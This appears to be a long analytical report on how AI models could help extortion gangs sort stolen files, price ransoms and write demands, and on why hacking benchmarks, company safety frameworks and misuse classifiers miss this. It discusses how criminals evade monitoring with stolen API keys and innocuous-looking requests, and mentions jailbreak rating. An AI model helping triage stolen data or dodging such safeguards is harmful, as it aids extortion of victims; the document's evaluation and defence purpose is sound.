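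The AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Expected damage fell in the ransomware scenario partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time were more likely to hinder or mislead an experienced gang than to help it obtain a larger ransom.

AI could reduce ransoms if an AI report overestimated what a victim would pay and led a gang to refuse a good offer. But a gang that found AI unhelpful could stop using it, so the availability of AI seems unlikely to reduce ransoms for long.

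The other reason is that the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more even ranges than the original estimates, which often had long upper tails because a few attacks cause enormous damage. This lowers the average even when the most likely value goes up. The researchers calculated averages for quantities such as damage by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. For example, if the ransom without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $200,000 to $10 million, the average is about $2.4 million. If a simulated expert then gives a most likely ransom of $1.1 million with AI, and a range of $500,000 to $3 million, the model's average falls by almost half, to about $1.3 million, even though the expert predicted a higher typical ransom.

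Murray and colleagues describe both causes and warn readers not to treat the numbers as forecasts. In the scenario that humans also assessed, the human experts expected AI to increase the total damage by much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by more than ten times as much. The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance of success, but the simulated experts gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. The apparent fall might have disappeared if people had also assessed the large-company scenario.

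The result for small groups that steal data with purchased passwords is closer to GTG-2002. In that result, the AI of October 2025 greatly increased the number of attacks but not each attack's chance of success. That plausibly explains how one operator reached 17 organisations by familiar methods. But this result also came from simulated experts, who had to infer everything from scores on hacking tests.

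Those scores are a poor basis for estimating ransoms. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable tests for skills such as social engineering, so they extrapolated from the hacking tests. An AI that can exploit a flaw in a web server may not be able to find the one damaging email in Ostrey's archive, and neither set of tests was designed to measure that ability.

The model also cannot show whether a gang's income is limited by break-ins or by its capacity to handle victims. It multiplies its four numbers together, so doubling the attacks always doubles the estimated damage. It does not account for a gang that can handle only eight victims and might earn nothing from another 20 break-ins.

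## What hacking tests of AI models score

The best-known hacking tests score breaking in, moving through a network and copying data out. None of them appears to score setting a ransom or writing to a victim, and only a few score anything close to sorting stolen files. So SaferAI's researchers had to rely on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate AI's effect on ransoms, and other researchers would have the same problem.

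### Puzzles and bounties

*Cybench* (2024) is a collection of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles from professional hacking competitions. The agent gets a description of the puzzle, any files it needs, and a computer on which it can run commands. It succeeds, and the task ends, when it submits the correct flag. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task, so Cybench can no longer distinguish between the best models.

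*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real software with known flaws. Companies had paid bounties to the people who reported these flaws. Depending on the task, the agent has to find, exploit or repair a flaw, and an automatic check determines whether it has succeeded.

BountyBench measures the "dollar impact" in its subtitle by bounties, which reflect how serious a flaw is. A ransom depends on what a particular victim stands to lose, and BountyBench doesn't put a price on the files an attacker could steal. A flaw in a file-transfer program might earn a single bounty of $10,000 and let a gang into a hundred companies, some with nothing worth hiding and others willing to pay $2 million.

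The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own puzzles. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes 71 of them, covering skills such as attacking websites and breaking codes. Each is scored by whether the agent captures the flag. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its puzzles cover only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks.

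One collection, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), comes closer to testing triage. Besides ten small ranges that exercise techniques such as guessing passwords and gaining administrator rights, it has a privacy test that scores how well a model finds and masks personal information in text. A gang sorting stolen files would also want to find personal information, but this is the easiest part of triage, and conventional search tools already did some of it in the Enron emails. The test doesn't score how well a model judges whose information would matter most to a victim.

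### The last step of "The Last Ones"

AISI also builds cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that CTF puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced AI, and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. The ranges therefore have various operating systems and realistic network layouts.

The best-known test is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the attack begins with initial network access, so the agent starts with the kind of access that Ostrey's access broker would supply. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent has to survey the network, steal passwords, reverse-engineer unfamiliar programs and move from machine to machine. McFadyen and colleagues describe the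 objective as copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model later finished it in 6 of 10. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can now download, finished it in 1 of 10. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would do against well-protected companies, but gangs can target companies with weaker defenses.

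After step 32, the agent has a copy of the data and a perfect score. A gang that had got this far at Ostrey would have 600 gigabytes of files but no money yet. It would still have to find out what it had taken, decide how much to ask for, contact the managers, prove the theft, keep them talking for days and turn cryptocurrency into cash without getting caught.

In the range's final step, the agent has to reach a database that the range's builders chose in advance as the sensitive one. The step therefore doesn't test triage, which is the task facing Ostrey's intruders, who can already open every file but do not know which ones matter.

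If an evaluator hides a flag in one of 400,000 files on Ostrey's server, an agent can find it by searching for the flag's format, without understanding any of the documents. If the evaluator instead asks which file Ostrey would pay most to keep private, the answer might be a price list showing that Ostrey charges its oldest customer 30% more than a newcomer. Nothing in the file marks it as sensitive, and a price list would be harmless at a company that charges everyone the same. To recognise this list's importance, the agent would have to compare it with other documents and understand how the oldest customer would react.

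Sorting stolen files can also involve far more reading than the test allows. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the range (a token is a piece of text, about four characters in English). If only 1% of Ostrey's 600 gigabytes were plain text, reading it once would take about 1.5 billion tokens, 15 times the limit. An agent could finish "The Last Ones" many times without showing that it can keep track of that much material.

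A test that starts later in an attack may still score the same things. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) includes two "post-compromise" exercises, set on networks that already contain malware and other traces of an earlier intruder. The attacker still works through passwords and machines, and the results are still measured in flags, including how many an AI defender can protect.

### What the companies' own tests cover

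AI companies publish their test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 highlights four cyber tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. All four concern finding or exploiting software flaws, which a gang that buys stolen passwords may never need to do. The choice is a little surprising, because Anthropic's investigators had already described monetisation work in detail in their account of GTG-2002.

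OpenAI uses some of the same tests. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Irregular, an outside firm, also tested the model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. The success rate for evading detection barely changed, at 52%. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

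Irregular's three categories go back at least to early 2025, when the firm was called Pattern Labs and supplied 50 unpublished challenges to Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, solved 11 of them. The model could run 30 commands per challenge, and it passed if the flag appeared in a command, in the command's output or in the model's own text. A model that printed a thousand files, one of which held the flag, would therefore have passed even if it never identified the flag.

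Rodriguez and colleagues list "artifact prioritization" as an information-gathering skill. It sounds like triage, but they do not explain it. A model still had to produce a flag to succeed, so at most, some challenges may have rewarded it for looking in sensible places first.

The table shows which kinds of work count towards a score in each set of tests.

| Test | Break-in | Movement through the network | Theft | Triage | Pricing | Messaging |
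|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Separate skills | No | No | No | No | No |
| BountyBench | Yes | No | Not separately | No | No | No |
| AISI's puzzles | Separate skills | No | No | No | No | No |
| "The Last Ones" | No, access is given | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| CAIBench | Yes | Partly | Not separately | Finding personal data only | No | No |
| Tests highlighted by Anthropic | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
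| Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Not reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately | No | No |

Current hacking tests therefore leave out nearly all monetisation work. Elsewhere in AI research, the Enron study and Ransomware 3.0 both tested models on one part of that work, picking out sensitive material. But those were single experiments by academics and company researchers, and are not among the tests that AI companies highlight when they release a model.

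The gap may not close soon, even though models now beat many of the existing tests. AISI says it is developing new ranges and adding active defences to them. This is a sensible way to find out whether models can attack companies with good security, but it makes the 32 steps harder without changing where the test ends.

### Google DeepMind's search for costly stages

Rodriguez and colleagues set out to find gaps of this kind. They argued that defenders learn little from tests of isolated skills, and that AI's main danger is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. They therefore divided attacks into seven stages, from reconnaissance to "Actions on Objectives", in which the attacker carries out the goal of the attack.

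To find the expensive stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the days of work and direct expenses needed to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. The researchers valued the work at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck.

The final stage was a bottleneck in five of the 13 attacks. The most common bottleneck, in nine attacks, was weaponization, which means preparing the malware or other tools.

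| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on Objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign sharply raises the averages for the final stage. Without it, the stage's average share of the cost falls from 17.6% to 11%, and its average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The shares in the table add up to about 100%, so they are presumably averages over all 13 attacks. If so, the final stage of SolarWinds cost about $6.6 million, or roughly 97% of the campaign's total.

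The final stage may appear to take little effort in most famous attacks because the attackers had only one victim to deal with, though Rodriguez and colleagues do not explain the pattern. The SolarWinds attackers, by contrast, hid malware in a software update that about 18,000 organisations installed. This gave them far more access than they could use, so most of their work was exploiting it. Cl0p had a similar problem with its MOVEit victims.

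The choice of attacks also limits what the survey can show about extortion. The researchers wanted cases with catastrophic or potentially catastrophic effects, such as loss of life or great economic damage. They included the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, WannaCry and NotPetya, but no case in which a gang relied only on the threat to publish stolen data. They separately listed typical bottlenecks for malware attacks such as ransomware, but that list ends with keeping control of the infected machines and doesn't include collecting the money.

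A more basic problem with looking for bottlenecks in past spending is that it reveals the stages AI could make cheaper but not the ones it could add. Conti and similar gangs left most of their stolen files unread, so an expert estimating the cost of repeating their attacks would record nothing for reading those files. Yet AI may matter most where it leads attackers to do work that used to be too expensive to attempt.

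Rodriguez and colleagues did have evidence of data triage. They drew on Google's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and their examples for the final stage of an attack include identifying "sensitive documents within large data stores". But the techniques they list for testing that stage are four ways of getting data out of a network: automatically, through a web service, through the attacker's control channel, or in encrypted form. In their conclusion, they say other tests neglect evasion, concealment and persistence, but they do not mention reading the stolen documents.

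### Whether cheaper extortion would cross a threshold

Some AI companies have promised to add safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability. Suppose a new model is no better at hacking than the last one, but can accurately read the files a gang has stolen, suggest a ransom and negotiate well. Whether it reached a new level would depend on whether the company defines its levels by hacking skill or by harm.

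OpenAI's top level, Critical, is based on hacking skill, so skill at extortion alone would not qualify a model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached that level because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

It is less clear whether the imaginary model would reach High, OpenAI's next level down. In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches High by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A shortage of people who can read stolen English documents is arguably such a bottleneck. However, the framework describes two ways to remove one: automating whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The imaginary model would do neither, so it would count as High only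 on a generous reading.

Google DeepMind's thresholds could more easily cover extortion. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the version published in April 2026, the company defines its critical levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Harm from extortion could add up across many attacks. If better triage and pricing raised the average ransom by $100,000 for 3,000 paying victims a year, criminals would take an extra $300 million, although no single attack would look unusual. The company would still have to decide that many moderate losses together count as severe harm.

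Someone would also have to estimate the harm. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it estimates the potential harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse using case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement, and calls the results highly uncertain because there is little historical data. Harm from extortion should be easier to estimate, because extortion happens every week and police, insurers and negotiators keep records.

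Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also lists harmful manipulation as a separate kind of misuse, but that category doesn't fit ransom negotiations well. A manipulator changes what people believe or want, while an extortionist can succeed by telling the victim the truth about what was stolen.

In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, had no formal threshold for hacking ability. The company restricts help with hacking anyway. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that Fable, which anyone can use, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for Mythos. A criminal who wants an exploit therefore has a reason to seek out Mythos, but one who wants a summary of a company's stolen accounts would probably find Fable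 just as useful, if he did not reveal how he got them.

So the definition of the risk can affect which safeguards a company builds and when. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes the danger as AI making it easier to exploit known vulnerabilities or discover new ways to attack. Safeguards against that danger would screen for requests about code and networks. Even if they worked perfectly, they could miss most requests for help making money from stolen data, which are about contracts, revenues and letters.

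### Why the tests end at theft

The simplest explanation is that flags are easy to score. A program can instantly compare two strings, with no room for argument, and repeat this for thousands of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every puzzle and told it whether each had succeeded. Having a person judge every answer would have been slow and expensive. There is no such check for whether a document is damaging, and even the lawyers in the Redgrave study often disagreed about relevance.

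That explanation is incomplete, because researchers already score judgement in other fields. The same study by McFadyen and colleagues includes HealthBench, in which models answer medical questions and another LLM grades the answers against criteria written by doctors. This kind of scoring is less certain than checking a flag, but evaluators evidently consider it good enough to use for medical questions.

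Realistic private data is harder to obtain than a realistic network. An engineer can build a convincing network of 20 machines from ordinary software, but the machines would also need 20 years of contracts, gossip and half-finished spreadsheets that refer to one another. Evaluators can hardly use files from real thefts, and a company that lent its own archive would be taking a serious risk. Public archives such as Enron's may already be in a model's training data, a problem that Rodriguez and colleagues avoided by using unpublished challenges. Ghanem's list of what makes a range realistic consists of operating systems, network layouts and defensive tools. These all matter for a break-in, but the content of the documents makes no difference when an agent only has to copy them.

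AI companies also treat reading and writing as general skills. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as setting a new standard in finance, among other fields, so it tests the model's financial analysis as a selling point. But a model that can analyse a company's accounts for an investor can do the same with stolen accounts. Hacking tests can at least identify requests that an AI company might refuse to most users, such as writing an exploit, whereas a test of reading accounts would measure an ability that nobody is going to remove.

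A model's hacking score doesn't measure how useful it would be for extortion. If a gang has bought access to Ostrey and copied the files without AI, a model that fails at step 11 of "The Last Ones" could still be the gang's most useful tool. Evaluators with limited staff could still reasonably test hacking first, because a model that breaks into well-protected systems could help somebody shut down a hospital or a power grid, while a model that reads contracts might make an existing crime more profitable.

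## How sorting, pricing and messaging could be tested

Testing whether AI models can sort stolen files, set ransoms and write demands might be a waste of time. Reading documents, estimating what a company can afford and writing a firm letter are ordinary office skills. Every capable model would pass the test, and no AI company would hold back a product because it summarises contracts well.

OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track support this objection. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. AI-assisted extortion is plausible, and nobody can take back medical records once a gang has published them. But criminals were sorting files, setting ransoms and writing threats long before LLMs, so the risk is hard to call net new. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’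 Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August, so the criteria may have changed.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, leads to a similar result. Anthropic first asks how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, and a jailbreak that adds nothing scores zero, the lowest rating. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that made a model find the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Getting a model to summarise a stolen contract would presumably score zero too, if any free chatbot can do it.

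The result of a test depends on what the gang would use without the new model. The model may add nothing for a gang that already uses another chatbot but a great deal for one that relies on keyword searches or on a member with poor English, though nobody has measured how much. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. For triage, those would be how quickly a gang finds the damaging files, how many victims' files it can get through, and whether it finds things it would otherwise have missed.

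A test could also measure the cost of reading stolen files, since a lower cost can make small companies worth extorting. It could also check whether an AI company's safeguards detect this kind of misuse, which would give the company a result it can act on.

The objection still holds for decisions about a single model. If a gang can download another model that reads contracts equally well, stopping Claude from reading them would inconvenience lawyers and accountants and barely slow the gang down. The test results would be more useful to insurers, who need to know whether ransoms are likely to rise, and to companies deciding which old files to delete.

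### Planted files in an invented company

The simplest way to measure recall is to invent a company and plant damaging files in its archive. Suppose researchers create 10,000 files, of which 50 are planted, and search them with an LLM and with keywords. The results might look like this:

| | LLM | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Files flagged | 120 | 400 |
| Planted files among them | 45 | 30 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
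| Precision | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| Time to check, at two minutes a file | 4 hours | about 13 hours |

Reading all 10,000 files at that speed would take 333 hours. Someone who checked the keyword results for four hours would have opened 120 files and found about nine of the planted ones, compared with 45 for someone using the LLM.

Saving nine hours would be worth only about $130 at the rate Conti paid its researchers, which was $2,250 a month, or about $14 an hour for a 160-hour month. The extra 15 files matter more if any of them would change what the victim is willing to pay. A model could have 90% recall by finding 45 mildly embarrassing files at Ostrey, yet miss the price list that shows the company overcharging its oldest customer. Researchers should weight each planted file by the damage it could do and check how highly the model ranks the most damaging ones.

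The planted files largely determine how hard the test is. A spreadsheet of passwords would mostly test what older software can already do. An email that describes a bribe without using any suspicious words would be harder to spot, and so would a document that is damaging only when read alongside another.

Researchers should also plant decoys, such as an alarming memo that the company has already published, or a table of supplier payments that looks like 60,000 people's bank details. They could then ask the model for a report on what it found and check every claim in it against the facts of the invented company. This would measure the accuracy of written findings, whereas tests of legal document review have mostly scored yes-or-no labels.

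False alarms are a bigger problem for criminals who struggle to understand the stolen files. On Anthropic's jailbreak scale, an attacker gains less if he needs expertise to pick out the useful results. In the example, 75 of the 120 files the LLM flagged are harmless. A fluent reader could discard them in two and a half hours, but a gang member who can't follow business English might not be able to tell which files to discard.

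Fifty planted files are enough for a rough estimate of a model's recall. If the model finds 45 of them, its true recall on files of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%. If only ten files are planted and it finds nine, the range is 60% to 98%, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one.

If an LLM writes the files for an invented archive, they may be tidier than real ones, and the planted items may be unrealistically easy for other LLMs to spot. Some of the 9,950 files meant to be harmless may be damaging by accident, so a person should read any that the tested model flags before counting them as mistakes. The researchers would have to keep the files private, because models could be trained on them and because a labelled collection of damaging documents would help gangs train their own models.

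### People with and without AI

To measure how much an LLM would help a gang, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to search the same archive for eight hours, some with ordinary search tools and others with an LLM as well. Each volunteer would then name the ten most damaging files and explain their choices. Comparing an LLM with keyword search wouldn't measure this, because it leaves out the gang members' own judgment. The researchers should also test the LLM alone, since they can't assume that adding a person improves the result. In QuasiLeak-Bench, people who had seen Claude's answers scored lower than Claude did by itself.

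The choice of volunteers may matter more than the choice of model. An LLM might do little for a corporate lawyer except save time. Gangs seem to have been short of people who read business English well, so the test should include volunteers with modest English and no legal training, alongside accountants who are fluent. If the volunteers with modest English did as well with the LLM as the accountants did without it, that would be direct evidence that AI can relieve the shortage.

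Researchers could test sorting without anyone posing as a criminal. They could ask volunteers which files would hurt Ostrey most if they leaked, a question Ostrey's managers would also benefit from asking before a break-in. But a defensive request can't show whether the model would help someone who openly planned to extort money, so researchers would have to test refusals separately.

### Forecasting ransoms from old negotiations

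Pricing is harder to test because nobody knows the right ransom. When Ostrey pays $550,000, the gang learns only that Ostrey's limit was at least that high. Ostrey had refused to pay $800,000, but companies often refuse an opening demand they could afford, so the limit might have been $560,000 or $900,000. If an LLM had recommended holding out for $700,000, the advice might have earned the gang another $150,000 or lost it the whole ransom. Victims who never pay reveal even less, since some would have paid a smaller ransom and others would not pay a criminal anything.

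Past negotiations could still provide part of the answer. Transcripts show the opening demand, later offers and often the outcome. Negotiating firms and insurers probably also know the victim's insurance cover and sometimes the most that its board had authorised. That sum is the closest available measure of the most the victim would pay, although a board may raise it as a deadline approaches.

Researchers could hide the outcomes and have a model forecast which victims paid. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

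*score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²*

Forecasts of whether a victim will pay can be graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the victim paid, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If a quarter of victims pay, giving every victim a 25% chance scores about 0.19, so a model would have to score lower than that to show any skill. Researchers could run the test once with only the victim's revenue and again with its accounts and insurance papers. If the forecasts hardly improved, reading stolen accounts would probably add little to the methods that Conti used.

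Old records contain only the demands that gangs actually made. If nearly all of them were close to 1% of revenue, there would be little evidence of what happens at 3%. A model could therefore forecast the outcomes of past demands accurately and still recommend a bad price. The sample is also small, as only about 53 of the public negotiations that Meurs and colleagues studied ended in payment. Some of the transcripts may also be in the models' training data.

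Recent private records would make a better test, but a model that could use them to predict the most a victim will pay would also be useful to a gang. Negotiating firms could reduce that risk by running the test on their own computers and publishing only the scores.

### Rating threats without making any

Professional negotiators should be good judges of extortion messages because they read them for a living. Researchers could show them opening notes to an invented company, some written by people and some by LLMs, without saying which were which. They could then ask what the negotiators would advise the company to do and, if the advice was to make an offer, how much it should be. This would be better than asking how frightening each note is, which would probably get vague answers.

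The notes should vary in content as well as authorship. Otherwise an LLM that had seen the stolen files might draw higher offers than a person who had not, and nobody could tell whether the writing or the information was responsible. Suppose the average recommended offer rises from $200,000 to $260,000 when a note cites specific files, but by only $5,000 when an LLM writes it. The benefit would then come almost entirely from triage, and a gang with a good inventory of the files would gain little from better writing.

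Negotiators may recognise an LLM's style, so the researchers should have them guess who wrote each note and check whether those guesses affected their advice. Negotiators are also likely to be calmer than a manager who has never received a ransom note. Their ratings may therefore understate how strongly the notes affect companies that negotiate without help.

An ethics committee should not let researchers convince a company that a thief has its patients' records, and managers who consented in advance would know that there was no thief. The closest acceptable substitute is probably the breach-response rehearsal that many companies already hold. A person could play the gang in some rehearsals and an LLM in others. The managers would be bargaining with pretend money, so the ransoms they agreed to would mean little, but researchers could measure how often the managers caught a false claim and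 whether they kept talking longer to the person or the LLM.

It is unclear whether AI companies would pay for such studies. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics objected when OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in its later Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. A company that already tests for manipulation could add extortion messages to its tests at fairly low cost, though its definition of manipulation may not cover truthful threats.

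### Watching for misuse

Besides tests of what criminals could gain from AI, companies can monitor how people use their models, which can reveal what criminals are doing and let the companies stop them. But most requests to summarise a folder of contracts are innocent, and a criminal's request looks innocent too when seen out of context.

After GTG-2002, Anthropic wrote in its full report that it had begun developing a classifier, an automated screening tool, for this type of activity. On its summary page, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had developed one. It doesn't explain in either place what the classifier looks for or how often it is right. A classifier that detected only hacking could catch a similar operation but miss a gang that used Claude only to read files.

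Anthropic has published more detail about its later safeguards, which focus on technical work. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models automatically block ransomware development and mass data theft, and that the company is developing ways to detect agents that carry out many attack steps on their own. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists copying stolen data off its owner's devices and encryption for extortion as prohibited, but does not list reading data that somebody has already stolen. The classifiers for the prohibited uses don't cover general financial crime, or fraud that doesn't involve malware or other hacking, though Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of what they leave out.

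Anthropic's rules are broader than the list. Its *Cyber Verification Program* loosens safeguards for approved security professionals but still prohibits extortion at every level of access. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but it has to recognise extortion before it can enforce the rule.

Extortionists are probably rare among people who ask for summaries, which makes them hard to find. Suppose a company receives a million requests to summarise business documents, 20 of them from extortionists. A classifier that catches 90% of the extortionists' requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 18 requests from extortionists and about 1,000 from innocent users. Anthropic accepts many false alarms about hacking, and deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers block more harmless requests than earlier models' classifiers did.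 Doing the same for financial documents would block auditors, whom Anthropic wants as customers.

Context can help identify misuse. A user who has just scanned a stranger's network and then asks for the most damaging contracts in a folder is much more suspicious than one who only asks about the contracts. In the Ethiopian attacker's logs, the models objected mostly when he turned from breaking in to making money, which suggests that they can use such context.

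An AI company could measure this by making an identical request for sensitive files from the same invented archive in several settings, including one with no sign of crime and one that ends in a demand for money. It would count how often its safeguards raised an alarm in each setting and compare that with how often real auditors set them off. If the safeguards responded only to the demand for money, the company would know that it was missing most triage.

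Stolen accounts weaken monitoring further. Anthropic describes criminals who steal the keys that companies use to pay for AI, so that the activity appears to come from the keys' owners. One hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. If the owner is an accounting firm, a request to analyse another company's finances would look routine. No one monitors a model that a gang runs on its own hardware, so researchers have to test the model to learn how it could help an extortionist.

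### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If a company can't watch how people use a model, it can try to make the model less capable before release. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026, planning to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to fears that increasingly autonomous AI will make hacking much worse.

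*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The removal therefore lowered the score, but by much less than the model had improved over Kimi K3.

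Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot cut the security material at two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. This may be why the model kept so much of its skill at exploiting flaws, which draws on a general understanding of software. Reading and writing depend even less on security material, because a model learns to understand a contract or write a formal letter from ordinary documents, which Moonshot had no reason to remove.

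The released model seems to read scanned financial documents well and make fewer factual errors than Kimi K3, which would help an extortionist working from scanned accounts. Maier reports that Moonshot claims the best result of any model, 64.4, on OfficeQA Pro v2, a test of financial analysis using scanned documents. On Moonshot's test of factual errors, 8.3% of the released model's claims were false, compared with 23.4% of Kimi K3's.

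A model's hacking skills don't always match its general ability. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in an independent British test of hacking skills. Someone who judged Kimi K3 by its hacking score could have seriously underestimated how useful it would be to a gang that already had the files.

Moonshot could not remove the skills used in triage in the same way without harming its product. It would have to train the model on fewer contracts, accounts and emails, which would make it less useful to the businesses that pay for it. It might instead train the model to refuse requests that mention stolen data, but a gang need not say where its files came from, and people who have the model's weights can retrain it.

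No published result compares how well the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro read documents. Moonshot could test this by running both on the same archive of planted files and counting how many each finds. The two versions would probably find about the same number, which would mean the removal made the model somewhat worse at breaking into Ostrey but no worse at reading stolen files.
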